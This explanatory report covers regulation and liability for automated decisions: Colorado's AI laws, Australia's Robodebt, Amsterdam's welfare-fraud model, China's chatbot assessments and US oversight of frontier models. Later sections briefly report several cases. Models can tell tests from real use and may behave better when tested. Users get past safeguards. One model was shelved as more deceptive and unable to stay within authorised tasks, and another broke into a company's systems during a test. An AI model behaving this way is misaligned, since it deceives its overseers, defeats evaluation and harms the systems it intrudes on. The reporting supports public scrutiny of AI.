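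**Notice.** The mortgage company must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and can do so with a prominent notice on its website. Within 30 days of refusing someone, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. Lenders already send refusal notices under federal law, and one notice can satisfy both laws if it contains everything each requires.

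**Correction and human review.** A refused applicant can correct false data but can't demand a change to the score. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not simply accept the tool's output. If a tenth of the mortgage company's 855 refused applicants asked for a review and each took an hour, the work would take one employee about two weeks. An employer that rejects 100,000 job applicants would have a better case that reviews aren't commercially reasonable.

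**Records.** For at least three years, both companies must keep records that show they complied. The act does not expressly require them to record approval rates for different groups.

**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the Attorney General must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation that he considers fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, assuming it would need two-fifths of one employee's time.

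### How the new law divides the blame

The new law relies on existing laws to ban discrimination, but changes how courts divide responsibility under the state laws. Either the developer of a tool or the customer using it can be liable, and the court allocates fault between them according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented or marketed, and the tool materially influenced the decision.

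Suppose a refused applicant proves discrimination and $100,000 in losses. The court finds the software company 60% at fault because it knew about the problem with short credit histories and did not disclose it. It finds the mortgage company 40% at fault because it never compared its approval rates. The software company would owe her $60,000 and the mortgage company $40,000. The new law does not make either company responsible for the other's share, so if the software company were bankrupt, she might collect only $40,000 unless another law let her claim the rest.

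If the mortgage company had instead bought a tool designed to predict who would answer an advertisement and used it to refuse loans, the software company would owe her nothing under this rule. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes an earlier draft that separated the two companies' liability further, holding the developer liable when customers used a tool as designed and the deployer liable when they did not. The final text lets a court find both companies at fault, which suits this case better because either could have noticed the gap.

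Software contracts often make the customer pay if someone sues the vendor. The new law voids any clause that makes another company pay for a company's own part in discrimination under Colorado law. This protects small lenders that can't negotiate with a large vendor, and it gives the vendor a reason to test its product. A developer that provided the required documentation can still enforce such a clause if the customer used the tool in a way the developer didn't intend. The law still allows both companies to buy insurance.

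The rule does not seem to cover damages under federal law. If the applicant sued under the federal Fair Housing Act, the software company might still be able to pass those damages on to the mortgage company.

### The same tool under both laws

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, before use | Describe how it tested for discrimination, and any known or foreseeable risks | Describe intended uses, training data and known limitations |
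| Mortgage company, before use | Start a risk programme, assess the tool's impact and notify applicants | Notify applicants |
| Either company discovers discrimination | Tell the Attorney General within 90 days | No duty to report |
| What the Attorney General can sue for under the act | Lack of reasonable care, or a breach of a specific duty | Missing notices, documents, records or reviews |
| Refused applicant | Sues under existing discrimination law | Sues under existing discrimination law, with fault divided by the new rules under state law |

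Under the 2024 act, the mortgage company would probably have found the gap at its first annual review, but the new act doesn't require anyone to look for it. The applicant does learn which tool the company used and who made it, which removes one of Shavell's obstacles to suing. But she still needs other applicants' results to prove disparate impact, and a reviewer who reconsiders only her file won't see the pattern.

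Applicants may have lost little when the impact assessment was dropped, since companies would have written their own and could have kept them vague. The annual review was a greater loss. For a lender that already has the data, it was probably the cheapest duty in the old act and the one most likely to reveal discrimination.

### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The Attorney General must adopt rules on refusal notices, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, but no final rules appear to have come out by early December. The statute's start date does not depend on the rules, and on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date as 1 January.

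The main dispute is over when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the October draft, the state would presume material influence if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and the decision matched it. The company could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that its staff had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful loan officer, for example, will often reach the same decision as an accurate tool.

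That is true, but the company has the records to show what its loan officer did, and the applicant doesn't. The presumption would also make it harder for companies to declare themselves exempt without evidence, as employers could under New York's bias audit law.

The October draft would also let a refused applicant get her score. Crenshaw warns that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. But one person's score reveals little, and federal law already requires lenders to disclose a credit score that contributed to a refusal.

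Business groups want at least another year to comply. Weiser's office has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

xAI's lawsuit could also resume. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave the company 28 days after the adoption of final rules to seek an injunction, and extended this to rules under any replacement law. If Weiser adopted them on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, listed the case as ongoing in June.

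The new law omits the duty to prevent disparate impact and the diversity exemption, the two provisions that the equal protection claim mainly attacked. xAI could still argue that the documentation duties compel speech. It made a similar challenge to a California law on disclosing training data, but a federal court refused to block that law while the case continued. xAI appealed.

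## Welfare decisions: Australia's Robodebt and Amsterdam's abandoned fraud model

Colorado's laws on automated decisions also cover essential government services, where the state is the deployer. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It rolled the scheme out nationally without properly evaluating the trials, and the debts had no proper legal basis. Amsterdam spent four years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it when the results were poor.

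### How income averaging created false debts

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office's records show only what an employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's real income.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. (The figures are invented, and all dollars in this section are Australian.) The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in that fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the July-to-June financial year without saying when she left.

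| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the government would demand $5,720 from someone who owed nothing. If the employer had given the right dates, averaging would have put all her wages before January and produced no debt. Averaging would still have failed for people with irregular hours. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students were especially at risk, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

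The government first sent a letter asking the person to explain the discrepancy online. If she didn't answer, the system averaged her income. It could do the same if she confirmed the annual total, which was correct. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but staff reviewed only the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt initially targeted 866,857 past discrepancies. It removed most staff from the process because the forecast savings depended on doing so.

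According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each on average. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

### A simple rule, not machine learning

Robodebt's central step was simple division rather than machine learning, but an AI system could fail in the same way. The government automated decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, left them to prove the decisions wrong, and did not find out how often the results were correct.

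The department could easily have tested averaging by applying it to 1,000 old files in which staff had established people's actual earnings, then counting the false debts. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the national launch in September 2016. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week.

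A European version of Robodebt might fall outside the EU's AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, however much harm those rules do.

### The warnings

The Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Average income can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it can't prove they owe a debt. Two departments shared responsibility. Social Services set welfare policy, and Human Services ran the payments and Robodebt.

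| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubt that averaging fits the law | Human Services keeps developing the idea |
| February 2015 | A briefing tells ministers that the law would have to change | The Cabinet proposal says no new law is needed and leaves out averaging |
| December 2016 | A national welfare body writes to the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
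| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether it is legal | Officials mislead him, and he reports that the debts are accurate on the available information |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permitted | Nobody finalises or acts on the advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says averages alone can't prove a debt | The government stops relying on averages alone in November |

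Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the next person to appeal could not easily learn of them.

The department tried something similar in court when a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in 2019. It recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. In a second case, *Amato*, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income could not establish a debt. A private company can also settle its weakest cases to avoid a precedent, but the government was meanwhile collecting the same kind of debt from hundreds of thousands of other people.

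### Refunds and two settlements

Victims started a class action in November 2019. The following May, the Solicitor-General advised that the government could not defeat the claim that it had kept money it had no right to. The government refunded what people had paid and cancelled the remaining debts. It paid another $112 million under the first settlement, approved in June 2021. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes these payments as similar to interest on the money people had repaid.

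A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. It brought out thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two victims used them to challenge the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office. For that claim, they would have had to prove that officials:

- acted beyond their legal powers
- knew this, or were recklessly indifferent to it
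- knew that their actions would probably cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to the risk
- did cause harm

The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million for compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs.

If the woman in the example had repaid part of her debt and registered in time, she could take a fixed $1,750 without further evidence. She could instead ask for an individual assessment, which might pay up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness as well as other losses. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments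 in mid-2028, almost nine years after averaging ended.

*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. That cost appears to include cancelled debts that nobody had paid. Refunds and the two settlements total about $1.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion.

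### Whether any official was held responsible

Scott Morrison, later prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the need for a new law had disappeared from the proposal. It referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC).

The NACC declined to investigate in June 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence (The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024)), but opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC 2026). Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the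 Ombudsman. The NACC cleared the other four. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that their key admissions during the investigation can't be used in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence.

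The settlement also means no court will rule on whether officials committed misfeasance. An expert quoted in SBS News' *$548.5 million* calls this "accountability avoided". Beach considered the misfeasance case stronger from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems were widely known, and thought the government would clearly have been liable for its officials' acts. But a trial would have delayed payment further, and the victims could have lost.

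In Shavell's analysis, liability fails when the injurer can't pay or nobody sues. Australia's government could pay, and people did sue, but the threat of compensation didn't prevent the harm. Taxpayers bore the cost years later, while the ministers and officials who ran the scheme were, in Beach's words, "insulated and detached" from the consequences. Liability therefore gives decision-makers little incentive to check a system themselves, which is a strong reason to require an outside check before a government automates decisions.

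The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

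The Netherlands had a comparable scandal that did involve an algorithm. Its government used risk profiles to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and some fell into poverty. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and let those with greater losses claim more. A public body assesses the claims, so the state that accused the parents also decides how badly it treated them. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. Such fines put a breach on record, but one part of the state pays them to another with public money.

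### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam started developing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid another such scandal. It gave several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their story appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

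A caseworker normally screens each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and catch a larger share of the applications that contained errors.

Amsterdam's model was an "explainable boosting machine", which shows how much each characteristic contributes to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

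The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on staff judgement.

### The first bias and the correction

Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model, converted to rates per 1,000 people, show why the choice of fairness measure matters.

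| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

New York's impact ratio would compare the first row. Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the third measure, it was harder on Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. If the true rate of problem applications differs between two groups, a model with errors generally can't make all these measures equal.

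The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Problem applications from people with a non-Western nationality counted for less, and their sound applications counted for more. The city did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and traits common among non-Western applicants.

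After the correction, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Western and non-Western applicants when run on past applications, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

### Why the model failed in live use

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications, this time in live use. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its selections were hardly any better. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

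The model and the caseworkers may have assessed different applicants, which would weaken the comparison between them. The journalists' story says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' analysis says that the model fully replaced caseworkers during the pilot. If the analysis is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results.

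The excess investigations probably arose because problem applications were much rarer among new applications than in the training data. Suppose a model catches 60% of problem applications and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. Among 1,000 training cases, half of them problems, it flags 450 and is right about two-thirds of them. Among 1,000 new applications with only 70 problems, the same error rates produce 321 flags, of which about 13% are correct. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold.

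The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction may have been fitted too closely to the old applications and overcorrected when the mix of applicants changed. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 of 800 women and 98 of 800 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. The pilot was therefore too small to settle the question. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate, and his team wanted about 12 more months of testing.

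Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, refused and ended the project in November 2023. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The pilot worked as a safety check. It revealed problems that tests on past data had missed, and the city stopped after 1,600 applications rather than hundreds of thousands. But some of those applicants faced needless investigations. The city could have avoided this by letting caseworkers make decisions while the model scored the same applications in the background.

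### The objection that no version would be fair enough

Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. After the council's first discussions with the city, the designers dropped age and several other characteristics from the model. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

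Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, objected that correcting for one trait could leave bias against a narrower group, such as migrant women. He also questioned whether a city should use other people's past behaviour to judge what someone will do.

The city carried on. De Koning later told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, gave a better answer when he said the city wanted to check only the people who needed checking. Caseworkers already screened every applicant, and they made biased mistakes too.

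That answer addresses de Zwart's point about hidden bias, which applies equally to caseworkers, but not the council's point about proportion. When problem applications are rare, even a fair model will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong, and the harm to them depends on what investigators do next. The city could have made investigations less intrusive without building a model.

Bodaar now says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Caseworkers have gone back to screening every application. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

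## General-purpose models: compulsory assessment in China, voluntary testing in the United States

Amsterdam knew what Smart Check was for, so it could count how often the model flagged sound applications. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a cover letter, repair software or explain how a virus spreads, and its developer can't know which tasks a customer will want. China requires companies to assess such models before offering them to the public. In the United States, federal testing was voluntary in 2026, but the government forced two models off the market that June.

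### Why a model with no single purpose is harder to assess

A tester can assess the breast scan program by collecting 1,000 scans and counting the missed tumours. But no set of questions represents everything people ask a general-purpose model, so the tester has to decide which dangers to look for and will miss any that nobody thought of.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails to break into a test network in an hour might succeed if given better tools and a week. A poor score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out.

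Even an accurate test score may not show whether a model is safe to release. A model that finds flaws in hospital software helps hospitals fix them but also helps criminals exploit them. Which effect is larger depends on who gets the model first and how quickly hospitals install the fixes.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. A model that can tell the difference could behave better during tests than in real use.

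### Who has to file in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only internally, or is still developing it, is exempt.

In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a safety assessment and an entry in a government register, known as a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, interprets this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. It had announced 346 filings by the end of March 2025. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has already filed can use a simpler registration process with a local office.

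The company does the first round of testing itself or hires an assessor. It sends the CAC's provincial office its assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data, and gives the office access to the model. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model with their own questions, and the CAC's national office makes the final decision.

### The numbers in the Chinese standard

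The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should contain. It is formally a recommendation, but companies follow it because officials use it to judge filings. Its approach and main thresholds come from TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024.

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
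| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer, from a bank of at least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two rows work together. A model that refused every question would pass the first of them and fail the second.

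These requirements are much firmer than the "appropriate level of accuracy" in the EU's AI Act, and the main sample is large enough that luck matters little. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on 1,000 questions. But a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers, and people have to judge what counts as acceptable.

The larger weakness is that the company writes the question banks, so it could train the model to pass those questions without improving its answers to others. The officials' own questions guard against this if the company can't predict them, much as the technicians' repeat measurements did in Gujarat.

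### How much of the test is political

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains eight risks involving content that violates "core socialist values". Several are political, including calls to overthrow the state, support for separatism and damage to the country's image. The group also includes terrorism, obscenity and false information. The second group covers nine kinds of discrimination, and the other three cover commercial wrongs, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers.

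Each risk in the first two groups must have at least 50 questions in the main bank. The eight political risks in the first group therefore account for at least 400 of the minimum 2,000 questions, or a fifth. The discrimination risks in the second group account for at least 450. The company chooses how to distribute many of the remaining questions, so political questions could make up much more than a fifth of the bank.

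The questions that a model should answer also include political ones, about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all of these, so it has to teach the model which answers officials will accept.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of the officials' own questions concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company guessed at what to change, and the model passed on the second attempt, after months.

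None of the 31 risks deals specifically with helping someone build a biological weapon or with a model escaping its developer's control. A model can also be politically cautious and still easy to misuse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. American models complied with 8%. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though CAISI belongs to a rival government and DeepSeek's own chatbot may have filters that the model alone lacks.

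### Failure and liability in China

A company that fails the assessment can't lawfully launch the service, but it can revise the model and apply again. If a filed service later produces illegal content, the company must stop generating the content, remove it, correct the model (for example, by retraining it) and report the problem. Officials can demand details of the training data and the algorithm. They can warn the company, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

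Chinese regulators also pursue services that skipped the process. The CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign that covered unregistered services and several kinds of misuse.

Filing doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. China controls models strictly before launch, but liability afterwards is fairly ordinary. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its image service had produced pictures of the copyrighted character Ultraman. In a case reported in January 2026, a man sued over a chatbot's false information about a university. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that a chatbot is a service, so strict product liability did not apply. He therefore had to prove negligence, and he lost, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot could make mistakes.

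### American testing agreements and the June order

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can decline to sign, and CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release.

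The government's interest had grown after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models carry out cyberattacks.
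2. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get it early.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump withdrew it in May after raising concerns that it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals.

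The final order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. It sets no penalty for declining to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that decline might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. Companies that hope to sell to the government may therefore not feel free to refuse.

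### Whether the government delayed a release

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

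Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied with the US order. Anthropic said officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

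On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's letter, in which Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department had also decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. By mid-July S&P Global (2026) described the controls as temporary and reported that the official in charge of export controls had told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

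This was a withdrawal after release, so it resembles a product recall more than a delayed approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of delay. On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI released it only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, so everyone else had to wait. It is less clear whether OpenAI had a real choice, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

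*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June decision a "de facto licensing regime". Bullock takes no side on whether Fable 5 was dangerous, but objects that the government used a power designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. A developer denied approval for a medical device would at least know which requirements it had failed to meet. Anthropic's customers, including organisations using the models to defend their networks, also had no warning.

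### A developer that stopped its own model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after its own tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *AI #195*.

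This is good evidence that self-assessment can stop a release despite a strong commercial reason to go ahead. OpenAI bore the cost of the delay while its competitors kept selling. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided how much to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same tests or how close earlier models came to failing.

OpenAI's record was also mixed. In July, during a test, one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after this public embarrassment, which may have made caution easier to defend inside the company.

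The break-in also led to a class action against OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised computer access. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even if the model acted autonomously. The case could help settle whether a developer is liable for what its model does without instructions.

### The September accord and its first deadlines

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress.

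Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He also praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. That difficulty is real, but it could equally justify paying for better examiners.

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

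Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, release two new models in the spring and receive its first audit in the summer without breaking its promise. The companies also hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that worked badly with breast implants.

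### What the EU, California and New York require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and fines have the same general cap as those for high-risk systems. But providers don't need the Office's permission to release a model.

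California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish their assessment results when they release a model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

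Neither state sets a safety level that a model must reach. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a minimal, general framework. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits, which the developer pays for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that stricter state bills had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law.

### Three federal bills

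*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
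| Federal safety standards | None that bind | A model must meet the terms for a licence | Government sets standards that models must meet |
| Before release | No licence needed, but the government can intervene | Developer needs approval | Commerce Secretary can block the model |
| Status | July version in committee, since revised | Introduced 3 December | Draft published 2 December |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new official would license the verifiers, and a company could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For a company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 1% of revenue for as long as the violation lasted.

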